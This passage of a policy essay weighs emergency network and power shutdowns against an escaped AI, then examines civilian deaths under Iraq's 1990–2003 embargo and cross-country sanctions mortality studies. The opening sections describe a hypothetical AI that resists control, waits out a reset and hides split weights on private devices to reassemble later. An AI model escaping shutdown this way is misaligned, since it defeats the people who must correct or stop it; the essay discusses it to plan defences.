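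An AI that resists control could wait for the reset and then continue. For this case, Gruetzemacher wants people to authorise each step, with more senior officials approving the more severe ones, a structure he borrows from nuclear strategy. This gives officials time to notice a false alarm, but waiting for proof that the threat is gone prolongs the shutdown.

Gruetzemacher says that circuit-breakers generally do not suit the most severe class, because a false alarm would do so much damage. But two of his other suggestions would make a false alarm more dangerous. He wants circuit-breakers to disconnect the system if someone compromises them, so anyone able to tamper with one could cause an outage. He also suggests that operators may need instructions to shut down critical infrastructure by default if they cannot reach the people in charge. An ordinary telephone failure could then contribute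 to a blackout.

The framework doesn't explain how to detect an escaped AI or how to tell an accident from deliberate resistance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* addresses part of this gap with five warning levels, meant to help policymakers monitor the risk. At level 0, nobody has observed any sign of loss of control in research, testing or ordinary use. An official deciding whether to close a network would also need to know whether a given alarm was real.

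### Removing the threat before restoring service

Gruetzemacher argues for waiting because a dormant copy of the AI might survive the shutdown. In his example, an AI splits its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and hides the pieces on phones and home computers. It leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When governments are reported to be lifting restrictions, the program reassembles the AI, which now has information about why its first attempt failed. The example is hypothetical and would require a lot of stolen access, but it shows why a network might still be unsafe when it is quiet.

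Authorities might then have to check millions of privately owned devices before reconnecting them. Gruetzemacher would use Vermeer's hunter/killer AI mainly at this stage, because it does not immediately cut off the computing and power an escaped AI needs. He also proposes a safe mode in which data centres could restart for inspection. If governments were still not confident enough, they could replace the network and computing equipment or keep some restrictions indefinitely. He thinks they would be unlikely to do so unless the incident had already caused damage close to the scale of human extinction.

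The order in which services return could matter as much to civilians as how soon they return. Gruetzemacher suggests that authorities could restore power while leaving networks disconnected, which would let hospitals run equipment and households heat their homes. But he warns that losing digital infrastructure for days could severely disrupt supply chains. A hospital with electricity could still run out of medicine if its suppliers could not take orders. He does not estimate how long removing the threat would take.

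### How severe an incident should be before a shutdown

Under Gruetzemacher's rule of proportion, a government should use a class of measures only when the incident is at least about as damaging as the measures themselves. A minor theft, for example, would not justify closing a region's networks. If closing them for a week would probably kill 500 people, an incident that had killed five would not justify it either, but one that had killed several hundred might.

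As he words it, though, the rule compares the shutdown with damage the incident has already done. A fast-spreading AI might pass the threshold only once it was too widespread to stop. Another incident might pass it after the worst was over, when a shutdown would save hardly anyone. A better rule would compare the harm of the shutdown with the harm it would probably prevent, taking into account the chance that the shutdown fails.

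Both comparisons need an estimate of the harm to bystanders, and neither Vermeer nor Gruetzemacher gives one in deaths or money. Gruetzemacher expects his most severe class to affect billions of people, but many of them might suffer only brief shortages.

### Whether preparation would make needless shutdowns likelier

Gruetzemacher argues that societies should prepare for shutdowns as well as for escaped AI. His priorities are food supplies, medicine supply chains and backup power. He notes that losing natural gas would be especially dangerous in a cold winter. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on their findings. Preparation would directly reduce the harm of a shutdown. He expects it would also make leaders more willing to order one when necessary, which would lower the risk of a much worse catastrophe.

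The RAND exercise partly supports this. Participants wanted shutdown plans that avoided catastrophic effects on residents and asked for backups of essential services. But none of the groups governed a well-prepared country, so the exercise could not show whether preparation changes decisions. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs could include better-protected infrastructure. That would test Gruetzemacher's claim, especially if some groups faced a false alarm.

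Fear of harming civilians is only one cause of delay. Colgan and colleagues describe legal obstacles to cutting power, which a store of food would not remove.

Gruetzemacher adds that an AI might be less likely to attempt a takeover if it expected people to shut down the infrastructure it needed. This is the weakest part of his case because it assumes the AI would weigh the risk much as a cautious government would, but he notes that a system expecting its developers to replace it soon might take large risks.

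The same readiness could lead to needless shutdowns, and under Gruetzemacher's threshold rule it would do so almost automatically. If preparation cut the expected deaths from the regional network closure from 500 to 100, a much smaller incident would justify it. Officials would then have less reason to wait for better evidence, and more of their alarms might be false.

Civilians could still be better off with preparation. In the example, each needless shutdown would kill one-fifth as many people as before, so needless shutdowns would have to become more than five times as frequent to kill more people in total. Nobody knows how much more frequent they would become. Preparation would also save lives in necessary shutdowns and ordinary disasters, so the case for it seems strong even if it makes leaders somewhat quicker to act.

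The larger danger is that leaders would overestimate how prepared the population was. Gruetzemacher is sceptical that existing government plans would work in a nationwide crisis. A ministry might count the medicine in its warehouses without checking whether trucks could deliver it while payment and ordering systems were down. Leaders might also have their own generators, secure telephones and food. If supplies reached government offices and wealthy districts first, the people deciding on a shutdown could feel ready for it while poorer patients were still likely to die.

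## Iraq under sanctions, 1990–2003

The United Nations cut off most of Iraq's trade in August 1990 and did not lift the embargo until May 2003. It first wanted to get the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, and then to make the government give up its weapons of mass destruction. But ordinary Iraqis depended on the same oil income and imported goods as their rulers, and the embargo became the best-known example of sanctions harming civilians. It also shows that evidence of such harm can be unreliable, since the most widely quoted death toll came from data that the Iraqi government had probably falsified.

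### An embargo on a bombed country

Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council passed Resolution 661, which banned most trade and financial dealings with Iraq. A committee of diplomats from the Council's 15 members, known as the 661 Committee, considered requests for exceptions, such as donations of food, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005). Iraq imported about 70 per cent of its food and needed to sell oil to pay for it, so the government quickly began rationing.

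In January 1991 a US-led coalition went to war to free Kuwait. Six weeks of bombing badly damaged Iraq's electricity, water and sewage systems. Uprisings followed in the south and in the Kurdish north, and many people fled their homes as the government tried to crush the revolts. The army later withdrew from three northern governorates, which held 15 to 20 per cent of Iraq's population and became an autonomous Kurdish area. The embargo still applied there.

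According to *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000), an article from the Middle East research group MERIP, embargoes damage health most when many countries impose them together, they cover most trade and they start quickly. The damage is also greater if the country relies heavily on imports and suffers other economic or social shocks at the same time. Iraq met all of these conditions, and a sudden network shutdown during a large cyberattack would meet many of them.

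### From lost electricity to disease

The International Study Team's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991) is the most detailed account of how the damage reached civilians. The team's 87 researchers visited Iraq's 30 largest cities in August and September 1991 without Iraqi government supervision.

Bombing during the war had severely damaged Iraq's power system and caused power cuts. Engineers had restored generation to about two-thirds of the 1990 peak with salvaged parts and improvised repairs, but they had run out of parts to salvage. The embargo made further repairs hard because foreign companies had built or supplied all the power stations and Iraq could not make replacement parts itself.

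Water treatment plants need electricity to run their pumps and chlorine to kill germs. Only one of the 18 plants that the team inspected was working at full capacity, and all of them were rationing chlorine. The team blamed the shortage of spare parts and chlorine more than war damage. In Baghdad and the south, sewage treatment had stopped for lack of power, so raw sewage flowed into rivers where children bathed and some people drew their drinking water. Sewage also leaked into broken water mains. The team tested drinking water from 158 homes, and in 106 of them it was heavily contaminated with coliform bacteria, a sign of sewage.

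Typhoid, cholera and gastroenteritis became epidemic. Hospitals had little or no chloramphenicol, an antibiotic for typhoid, and few fluids for patients with severe diarrhoea. In several hospitals, sewage had backed up into the wards. Food prices had risen by 1,500 to 2,000 per cent since August 1990 while most people's earnings had stayed about the same, and the government's rations covered at most half of what people needed. Malnourished children catch infections more easily, which then worsen their malnutrition.

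Differences within Iraq support this explanation. By the time of the survey, Baghdad's water supply had improved and its risk of infectious disease had fallen substantially, while disease in the south was still at or near epidemic levels.

The team also asked mothers about the births and deaths of their children. *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (Ascherio, Chase, Cote and colleagues, 1992) analysed the answers for 16,076 children. After the war began, children under five died at 3.2 times the earlier rate, which meant about 46,900 excess deaths between January and August 1991. The rate rose fourfold for babies aged one to eleven months but less than twofold for newborns. This fits a rise in infections from food and water, which breastfed newborns are less exposed to.

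Sanctions were not the only cause of these deaths, and the International Study Team considered it nearly impossible to separate the effects of sanctions, war and unrest. Mortality rose most in the north, to more than five times its earlier level, and the team thought the flight of the Kurds had contributed significantly. Mortality also rose by about 70 per cent in Baghdad, which had no uprising.

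### The claim of half a million dead children

In 1995 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) surveyed families in Baghdad, using interviewers supplied by the Iraqi government. The results suggested that the death rate of children under five had risen almost fivefold since the embargo began. Two researchers, Sarah Zaidi and Mary Fawzi, applied the Baghdad figures to the whole country, attributed the entire increase to sanctions and estimated that 567,000 children had died. *Truth and death in Iraq under sanctions* (Spagat, 2010) recounts that in 1996 a television interviewer asked the American diplomat Madeleine Albright whether half a million dead children were worth it. Albright did not dispute the number and replied, "we think the price is worth it".

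Zaidi returned to Baghdad in 1996 to check the findings, and teams that included a foreign supervisor and a Jordanian interviewer revisited 20 of the survey's 64 neighbourhoods. They confirmed only nine of the deaths that families had reported the year before and could not fully confirm 65 others. The new interviews gave a rate of 38 deaths per 1,000 births instead of 198. When Zaidi returned in 1997, some mothers changed their answers again. She partly retracted the original findings that year, suggesting that the true rate lay between the two, but few people noticed. She later told Spagat that some Iraqi interviewers had probably recorded deaths that had not happened or had happened outside the survey period.

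In 1999 a much larger survey by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, seemed to show that the original claim had been right after all. It covered about 24,000 households in the centre and south and 14,000 in the Kurdish north. In the centre and south, the Iraqi government supplied the interviewers, who were junior doctors and recent medical graduates. An independent panel of experts reviewed the survey and found no problems. *Sanctions and childhood mortality in Iraq* (Ali and Shah, 2000) reported that under-five mortality in the centre and south had more than doubled, from 56 per 1,000 births in 1984–89 to 131 in 1994–99. In the north it had fallen from 80 to 72.

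UNICEF's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had continued to fall as it had in the 1980s. Assuming instead that mortality would have stayed level, the same data give about 400,000 excess deaths. Other researchers' estimates were far lower. Richard Garfield, an expert on the health effects of sanctions, compared more than two dozen studies and estimated 227,000 excess deaths from 1990 to March 1998, according to The Nation's *A Hard Look at Iraq Sanctions*. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites an estimate by Mason and colleagues of no more than 68,000 for 1991–96.

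Critics of the embargo cited the 1999 survey as evidence that the embargo had caused the deaths. The US State Department used the same survey to blame the Iraqi government, because children were doing better in the north, where the UN managed the relief. MERIP's *UNICEF Establishes Blame in Iraq* (1999) was sceptical of both accounts. In 2010 the former British prime minister Tony Blair cited a figure of 130 deaths per 1,000 to argue that the invasion had saved children's lives, since the rate was by then only 40.

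### Why the 1999 survey is probably false

National surveys in 2004, 2006 and 2011, after the fall of Saddam Hussein's government, found no such rise. All three put under-five mortality at about 40 per 1,000 births in 1995–2000. The 2004 survey team thought mothers were leaving out many deaths, so they interviewed every household again, but the rates were still surprisingly low.

| Survey | Area | Who supplied or ran the interviews | Under-five deaths per 1,000 births |
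|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, International Study Team | All Iraq | Foreign team, mostly Jordanian interviewers | 43 in 1985–90, 128 in January–August 1991 |
| 1995, FAO | Baghdad | Iraqi government | 41 in 1985–90, 198 in 1990–95 |
| 1996, repeat interviews | Part of Baghdad | Iraqi staff with foreign supervisors and Jordanian interviewers | 38 |
| 1999, UNICEF | Centre and south | Iraqi government | 56 in 1984–89, 131 in 1994–99 |
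| 1999, UNICEF | Kurdish north | Kurdish authorities | 80 in 1984–89, 72 in 1994–99 |
| 2004, 2006 and 2011 | All Iraq | New Iraqi authorities with international support | About 40 in 1995–2000 |

*New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (Dyson 2009) found that neither of the two newer surveys then available showed a sharp rise in child mortality in the early 1990s. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli 2017) added the 2011 survey and concluded that Saddam's government had manipulated the 1999 data to get the embargo lifted. Dyson and Cetorelli think this happened either during the interviews or when staff entered the results into computers.

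Dyson and Cetorelli infer this from the pattern of results, and UNICEF has not published the original data. But their case is strong. The government had a motive, controlled the interviewers and had apparently interfered with the 1995 survey. In the Kurdish north, which the government did not control, the 1999 survey roughly agrees with one published in 2008, but in the centre and south its death rate is more than twice as high. According to Spagat, the 1999 and 2008 surveys put deaths per 1,000 births in the mid-to-late 1990s at 68 and 78 in the north, and at 130 and 56 in the centre and south.

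The later surveys probably missed some deaths, because mothers may not mention children who died many years earlier. But this does not seem to explain why those surveys found fewer deaths than the 1999 survey. People should forget deaths from the 1980s more often than deaths from the 1990s, which would make the gap larger for the 1980s, but Spagat found that it was about twice as large for the 1990s. An Iraqi census from 1997 also suggested lower mortality, but it had serious errors, and researchers who defended the 1999 estimates argued that it was no reason to doubt them. The three later surveys are much better evidence than the census.

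If the 1999 data are false, the State Department's argument fails along with the Iraqi government's. Children were probably not dying at a higher rate in the centre and south than in the north, so comparing the regions cannot show that Saddam's handling of relief killed children. Blair's claim also fails, because most of the improvement he described never happened.

### What remains established about the harm

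There is good evidence of a health emergency in 1991, because the researchers who documented it worked independently of the government, but the size of the emergency is less certain. Some families in the 1991 survey gave no date for a child's death, and Dyson and Cetorelli think the survey understated mortality before the war and overstated it afterwards. Later surveys show only a slight rise in 1991. The estimate of 46,900 excess deaths may therefore be too high, and nobody knows how many of those children would have lived if the war had happened without an embargo.

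Sanctions may also have kept child mortality from falling. On ZNetwork, a critic of Spagat pointed out that Saudi Arabia's rate fell from 44 per 1,000 in 1991 to 26 in 1998, while Iraq's barely changed. From that comparison, they estimated that the war and sanctions had killed more than 100,000 children by about 2002. But Iraq had been falling behind its neighbours since the early 1980s, when it was at war with Iran, and it made little progress after the embargo ended, so sanctions were probably only one of several causes.

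Dyson and Cetorelli call sanctions "a very small part" of the troubles that Saddam brought on Iraq. Their mortality figures cannot establish this, because they cover only children under five. In 1991 the International Study Team reported that teenagers with diabetes were dying for lack of insulin and that heart patients could not get their medication. MERIP estimated that national income per person had fallen from about $3,500 to under $700. None of the child mortality surveys measured how many adults died as a result. Researchers have since tried to estimate deaths at all ages by comparing many countries.

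### How Oil-for-Food worked

The Oil-for-Food Programme was a large humanitarian exemption to the embargo. It allowed Iraq to sell oil and buy civilian goods without the government receiving the money. In 2004 the UN appointed the Independent Inquiry Committee, led by the American economist Paul Volcker, to investigate the programme. The committee describes in detail how the system worked.

1. For each period of 180 days, the Iraqi government wrote a plan of what it would buy, and the UN Secretary-General approved it.
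2. Iraq chose companies to buy its oil, at a price the 661 Committee had approved.
3. The buyers paid into an escrow account, a bank account that the UN controlled and the Iraqi government could not draw on.
4. The UN divided the money. At first, 53 per cent was for goods for the centre and south, 13 per cent for the north and 30 per cent for victims of the invasion of Kuwait. Most of the rest covered the UN's costs and weapons inspections.
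5. Iraq chose the suppliers for the centre and south. UN staff checked each contract against the plan and passed it to the 661 Committee for approval.
6. Inspectors checked the goods when they entered Iraq, and the UN paid the suppliers from the escrow account.
7. The government distributed the goods in the centre and south, including a monthly food ration. The UN ran the programme in the north.

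The 661 Committee decided only by unanimous consent, so any one of its 15 members could block a contract. The main concern was "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as chlorine, which purifies water but can also be used as a chemical weapon. The United States and Britain put holds on hundreds of contracts because they suspected a dual use, according to MEMRI (2005), a research institute that monitors Middle Eastern media.

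The Security Council later let UN staff approve some kinds of goods themselves. Until May 2002, however, most civilian goods still needed the 661 Committee's approval, even if nobody had a particular reason to suspect them. After that, only contracts for goods on a special list had to go to the committee. The war that ended oil exports under the programme began only ten months later.

### What arrived, and how late

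By November 2003 the programme had delivered almost $31 billion of goods, including about $13 billion of food and more than $2 billion of medicine and health supplies, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *In Brief* (2003). Between 1996 and 2002, the daily food ration rose from about 1,200 to 2,200 kilocalories per person, and malnutrition among young children in the centre and south fell by half.

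That office ran the programme and so had a reason to present it favourably. But the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Iraq Oil-for-Food Programme*, which harshly criticises the UN's management, also credits the programme with preventing widespread hunger and saving many lives. The number of lives saved is hard to estimate. The later surveys show no high peak in child mortality before the programme began, so the programme may have reduced hunger and illness more than it reduced deaths among young children.

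The relief programme's first food arrived in March 1997 and its first medicine in May, more than six and a half years after the embargo began. Iraq had rejected two earlier offers in 1991, saying they infringed its sovereignty. The Independent Inquiry Committee concluded that the real reason was Iraqi leaders' fear that a relief programme would reduce the pressure on the Security Council to end the sanctions. That fear had some basis. The United States supported the 1995 resolution that created the programme partly because other countries were losing patience with the embargo, and the inquiry found that the programme did help to keep the embargo going. Civilians went without relief for years while the two sides bargained over it.

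The programme was also slow to pay for repairs. At first it concentrated on food and medicine, but in early 1998 the Secretary-General reported that failing infrastructure was making them less effective. A child treated for diarrhoea could easily fall ill again if the water at home was still contaminated. The UN extended the programme to infrastructure that May, nearly seven years after the International Study Team had warned that Iraq needed spare parts as urgently as food.

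Oil production was another limit. In 1998 the Security Council more than doubled the amount of oil Iraq could sell, but Iraq's oil industry was too run-down to produce that much. Until that June, the Council had refused to let Iraq spend the programme's money on oil equipment. Oil prices were also low, so Iraq could not take full advantage of the higher limit until mid-1999.

### How the government made money from relief

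The government could not draw on the escrow account, but it could choose its trading partners. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) describes how the government used this power first to win political support and then to demand secret payments.

Iraq gave oil contracts to companies from countries it considered friendly, especially permanent members of the Security Council that might help end the embargo. Russian companies received almost a third of the sales. Iraq also allocated oil to influential foreigners who opposed sanctions, and they could profit by passing it on to established traders. From autumn 2000 the government demanded a surcharge, usually 10 to 30 cents a barrel. Buyers paid it into Iraqi-controlled accounts in Jordan and Lebanon, or in cash at Iraqi embassies. The surcharges raised $228.8 million. Iraq stopped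 them in autumn 2002 because members of the 661 Committee had started setting oil prices retroactively, which made the oil less attractive to buyers.

Kickbacks on imported goods raised much more, over $1.5 billion. From mid-1999, suppliers had to pay inflated fees for transport inside Iraq. From mid-2000 they generally had to pay another ten per cent, often described as a charge for "after-sales service". Many recovered the money by raising their prices. For example, a company selling medicine worth $1 million could write a contract for $1.1 million, secretly send $100,000 to the Iraqi government and collect the full amount from the UN, so that money meant for medicine went to the government instead.

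The inquiry linked kickbacks to contracts held by 2,253 companies, though some may not have known what their agents were paying. UN staff checked contract prices, but the system relied heavily on the honesty of people who profited from it. The bank that held the escrow account also worked for oil traders, some of whom asked it to keep their involvement secret from the UN.

The Independent Inquiry Committee estimated that Iraq smuggled $10.99 billion worth of oil outside the programme, about six times the $1.8 billion it took from surcharges and kickbacks. Stricter checks on food and medicine contracts would therefore have left most of the government's illicit income untouched. Thousands of vehicles crossed the border with little or no inspection, because UN inspectors were responsible only for goods and oil in the programme. The committee also found that disagreements among UN member states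 had allowed large-scale smuggling to continue.

### Whether the embargo strengthened the government

Most of the relief still reached civilians. The kickbacks came to about 4.5 per cent of the $34.5 billion in humanitarian contracts, although overpriced, poor-quality and diverted goods added to the loss. In 1991 the International Study Team described the ration system as equitable and efficient, and Dyson and Cetorelli think it helped keep child mortality down. A government that only wanted to enrich itself would probably have run the ration system worse.

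But rationing also made people more dependent on the government. By 1991, ordinary earnings bought less than seven per cent of the food they had bought before the crisis. A family that lost its ration could not have afforded to replace it, so even an unspoken threat to withdraw rations could have discouraged dissent. The original ration system did not reach areas outside the government's control, especially in the north.

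One story suggests how officials could use food to gain cooperation. An Iraqi doctor told a journalist quoted by Spagat that hospitals kept children's bodies so that the authorities could stage mass funerals and blame the sanctions. Parents went along partly out of fear, but they also received 50 kilograms each of rice and flour. This single account, given after the invasion, doesn't show how often officials gave or withheld food for political reasons.

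The evidence that the embargo shifted resources towards Iraq's rulers is therefore mixed. They gained billions of dollars in secret income and more control over food, but lost direct control of the much larger income from legal oil sales. Their share of the country's wealth could have risen even if they had less money than before. Saddam stayed in power until the 2003 invasion, but he had also survived a long war with Iran before the embargo, so his survival does not prove that sanctions helped him.

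Iraq was also unusual in having oil that neighbouring countries wanted to buy and a state that could feed most of the population. A poorer or weaker government might have had less to smuggle and less control over relief, though armed groups or traders could have taken its place.

If a government shut down a network to stop an escaped AI, the officials and companies deciding who stayed connected could similarly favour their friends. The AI might also hide in a hospital or payment system that the government had exempted from the shutdown.

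## How many deaths sanctions cause across countries

A study of one country, such as Iraq, is limited by the quality of that country's data and can rarely show what would have happened without sanctions. Some researchers have therefore compared many countries over several decades. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, The Lancet Global Health, 2025) gives the most widely quoted result. It estimates that unilateral sanctions by the United States and the European Union cause 564,258 deaths a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 367,838 to 760,677. Most other research also finds that sanctions harm health, but this number depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

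### How the study separates sanctions from crises

Rodríguez and colleagues used data on 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. They took the dates of sanctions from the Global Sanctions Database and counted only sanctions imposed by the US, the EU or the UN. They classed sanctions as unilateral if the US or the EU imposed them without a UN regime against the same target. Economic sanctions restrict trade or finance, while non-economic ones restrict things like arms sales, military aid and travel. The death rates come from UN agencies and the World Bank, and rely partly on surveys and censuses.

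For each of seven age groups, the researchers fitted this equation:

ln(death rate) = γ × sanctions + β × other conditions + country effect + year effect + error

"Sanctions" is 1 in years when the country was under sanctions and 0 otherwise, so γ measures how much higher the death rate was under sanctions. The country effect accounts for things about a country that don't change, such as its geography, and the year effect accounts for worldwide changes, such as new medical technology. The other conditions are income per person, the ratio of dependants to working-age people, the rural share of the population, girls' schooling, democracy and whether the country was at war.

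The main difficulty is that governments usually impose sanctions on countries already in trouble. A coup, for example, can both provoke sanctions and close clinics, so more children might die even if the sanctions did nothing. The researchers tried to deal with this in four ways.

They first reweighted the data so that the comparison group resembled the sanctioned countries, a method called entropy balancing, which can correct only for measured differences. They also tracked death rates from three years before sanctions began, and found no significant difference before the start but a rise afterwards. Finally, they ran a Granger test and found no link between present deaths and future sanctions, which might have appeared if rising mortality led to sanctions.

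The fourth method uses votes in the UN General Assembly. The US and Europe seldom impose unilateral sanctions on countries that vote as they do, so voting patterns help to predict sanctions. If votes have no other connection with health, a link between voting and mortality should reflect the effect of sanctions. This method also linked sanctions to higher infant mortality, but its estimates are suspiciously large. It puts the rise at about 40 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent in the main analysis. The researchers note that the method applies only to sanctions connected with differences in foreign policy, and such sanctions might be harsher than average. The estimates could also be high because governments that oppose the West in votes run their economies or hospitals differently.

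### Results by age and type of sanction

The study reports its results in log points, which are hundredths of a unit on the natural logarithm scale. It estimates that sanctions of any type raise the death rate of children under five by 8.4 log points, or about 8.8 per cent (e^0.084 ≈ 1.088). In a country where 50 of every 1,000 children die before the age of five, the number would rise to about 54.4, with a 95 per cent interval of 52.0 to 56.9 (3.9 to 13.0 log points). By comparison, the discredited 1999 survey of Iraq showed a rise of about 85 log points.

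The table gives the main estimates in log points. An asterisk marks those that are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so chance could more easily explain them.

| Age group | Any sanctions | Economic | Non-economic | Unilateral | UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns (0–27 days) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.1* | 4.9 | 1.8* |
| Under 1 year | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 1.9* |
| Under 5 years | 8.4 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 0.2* |
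| 5–10 years | 7.6 | 7.5 | 6.7* | 5.6 | 5.9* |
| 10–15 years | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.8* | 3.1* | 7.1* |
| 15–60 years | 3.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 0.5* |
| 60–80 years | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.2* |

Young children have the largest percentage increases. Older people's smaller increase still means many deaths, because their death rates are higher to begin with.

When the researchers included US, EU and UN sanctions in the same equation, US sanctions appeared to account for most of the effect. The researchers suggest that US sanctions are more often meant to bring down a government or change its behaviour by damaging the economy, and that the dollar's role in international banking makes them harder to avoid.

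The estimated effect of UN sanctions on deaths is very uncertain. For children under five, the estimate is close to zero, but its margin of error runs from a fall of about 11 log points to a rise of about 11. When the equation also includes unilateral sanctions, the UN estimate rises to 8.0 log points, close to the 8.5 for unilateral sanctions, but it is still not statistically significant. Rodríguez and colleagues warn that UN sanctions may have a substantial effect that they cannot detect with their data.

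The estimates for non-economic sanctions are a reason to doubt that sanctions caused all the deaths attributed to them. An arms embargo or travel ban should reduce a clinic's budget less than a trade embargo, yet in the table economic and non-economic sanctions have similar effects on young children. Countries often face both at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. But some of the deaths could also come from the wars and political crises that lead to both kinds of sanctions.

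### From percentages to 564,258 deaths, and to 777,000

The researchers estimated how many people would have died in each country without sanctions and subtracted that from the actual number of deaths. For example, if a country has a million births a year and sanctions raise its under-five mortality from 50 to 54.4 per 1,000, the researchers would attribute about 4,400 deaths to the sanctions. They added up these differences across all ages and countries and gave annual averages for 2012–21.

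They compared the result with annual war deaths, which are about 106,000 in battle and about half a million when civilians are included. Over the whole period since the early 1970s, children under five made up 51 per cent of the deaths they attributed to sanctions of any type.

A larger figure, 777,000 deaths a year, is the study's estimate for "global sanctions", which it defines as all sanctions by the US, the EU or the UN, including arms embargoes and travel bans. The exact estimate is 776,610, with an interval of 526,543 to 1,026,678. The estimate for economic sanctions alone is 628,860. The New American's *Sanctions Kill as Many People as War, Study Says* attributed the larger figure to "global sanctions" in 2025 after using "global" for decisions by the UN, so a reader could easily think it counts deaths from UN sanctions alone. The study's categories overlap, so adding the totals or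 subtracting one from another doesn't give the toll of UN sanctions.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer said that US sanctions killed about 38 million people between 1971 and 2021. Oberg (2026), in *What Mearsheimer Gets Right — and Wrong — About 38 Million Sanctions Deaths*, objected that the underlying study also covers European sanctions, and that multiplying its annual estimate of 564,000 deaths by 50 gives only 28.2 million. Even that total is unsound, because in the 1970s fewer countries were under sanctions and many more children were dying of all causes. Oberg also writes that the researchers speak only of deaths "associated with" sanctions, but in places the researchers do say "caused".

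### Other estimates

A 2021 study by the economists Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier measured life expectancy instead of deaths. They used entropy balancing to compare 98 poorer and newly industrialised countries between 1977 and 2012. An average episode of UN sanctions cut life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years, and US sanctions cut it by 0.4 to 0.5 years. Women lost more than men, and countries with better political conditions lost less.

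The two studies agree that sanctions shorten lives but disagree about which ones do the most harm. One possible reason is that the life expectancy study ended in 2012, so the severe UN embargoes of the 1990s made up more of its evidence. Most UN sanctions since then have aimed to spare civilians. The 2025 Lancet study includes both periods, though, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. In *Beyond national resilience*, a letter responding to the Lancet study, Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025) asked for a direct comparison that could settle the question.

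Governments can also suspend aid as a punishment, which Rodríguez and colleagues do not count as a sanction. *The impact of aid sanctions on maternal and child mortality, 1990–2019* (Gibson, Wise and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study, examined 88 such suspensions in 67 low- and middle-income countries. Health aid fell by about 17 per cent, or $16.4 million a year for the average country. Mortality rose by 3.1 per cent for infants, 3.6 per cent for children under five and 6.4 per cent for mothers, though the uncertainty interval for children under five just includes zero. Five years of aid sanctions, the median length, would cancel about 60 per cent of the average improvement in maternal mortality over the three decades studied.

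In a review for the World Health Organization, *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, Pinna Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann (2023) found 31 studies that estimated an effect on health or health systems. They set aside four because someone may have falsified the data, and 21 of the remaining 27 consistently found harm. Nearly all the studies had serious weaknesses, which makes that count less convincing. If they all failed to account for war and misrule, for example, they could all be wrong in the same direction.

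### How sanctions can lead to deaths

Sanctions can reduce a government's income by shrinking exports and the wider economy, leaving less money for clinics, vaccines and clean water. Pinna Pintor and colleagues describe a study comparing many countries, which found that spending on disaster preparedness fell by 8 to 18 per cent under sanctions. Families lose income too. US sanctions on mining controlled by armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo appear to have raised infant mortality by cutting what local people earned from the mines.

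Lower exports also leave a country with less foreign currency to pay for imports. Medicine can run short even when sanctions permit it, because banks, insurers and shipping companies may refuse to handle the trade. One study found that 13 of 26 medicines became less available in Iran. Imported medicines were affected most, but those made in Iran with foreign ingredients also became scarcer. Sanctions can also hamper health services directly if aid organisations cannot pay staff or fear breaking the rules.

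Governments can prevent some of the harm. According to the review, infant mortality in Cuba and Haiti kept falling under sanctions, partly because of extra food for vulnerable groups and promotion of breastfeeding, but older children in Haiti did worse.

The harm seems to grow with time. Rodríguez and colleagues found that economic sanctions raised infant mortality by 5.9 log points in the first three years, 8.3 in the next three and 10.0 after that, though the margins of error overlap widely. The harm could grow because families use up their savings and equipment wears out, but the countries that stay under sanctions longest may also have the worst governments or wars. Gibson and colleagues avoided part of this problem when they traced effects over time by using only episodes of at least five years, which kept the same countries in the comparison.

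### Whether the crises explain the deaths

A country's existing crisis can distort estimates of how many deaths sanctions cause. Researchers at a health centre in Haiti found that more young children died during the sanctions of 1991–94 than afterwards. But mortality had also been higher before the sanctions, when the country was already unstable and violent. Comparing only the years during and after sanctions would attribute some of the effects of that violence to the embargo.

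Rodríguez and colleagues account for whether a country was at war, but not for how severe the war was, so a small border conflict counts the same as a civil war that destroys most of the hospitals. Their measure of democracy is a poor guide to how well a government runs its health service. They reply in the article that the effect remains in most of their tests when they also account for trade and economic policy, and that mortality was not rising unusually before sanctions began. This is good evidence against a slow decline as the explanation, but weaker evidence against a sudden crisis, such as a coup that leads to sanctions within weeks and keeps hospitals closed for years.

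The method could also understate the harm. Sanctions kill people partly by making countries poorer, and the main analysis may miss some of these deaths because it compares countries with similar incomes. Pinna Pintor and colleagues warn about this problem in earlier studies.

The dispute over Venezuela has been particularly bitter. In 2019 Weisbrot and the economist Jeffrey Sachs blamed US sanctions for more than 40,000 deaths there in 2017–18. Brookings' *Revisiting the evidence* replied that the economy was already collapsing and that the two had no proper estimate of what would have happened without sanctions. The 2025 study does have a comparison group, but the dispute continues. Santos, Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles argued in 2026 that most of the fall in income came before the sanctions and that the decline did not speed up afterwards. Rodríguez's *The Role of Sanctions in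 Venezuela's Collapse* (2026) called both claims false and said that their argument also ignored oil prices.

In a second reply, *On the implausibility of the benign sanctions hypothesis*, Rodríguez calculated that his critics' projections imply Venezuela's income per person would have fallen to $107 without sanctions, lower than in any economy on record. If he is right about what they projected, this is a strong objection to their method, but it does not show how much of the actual collapse sanctions caused. Rodríguez also has a stake in the subject, since he directs the non-profit Oil for Venezuela and has been an expert witness in litigation involving the country.

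### How the study codes sanctions and counts deaths

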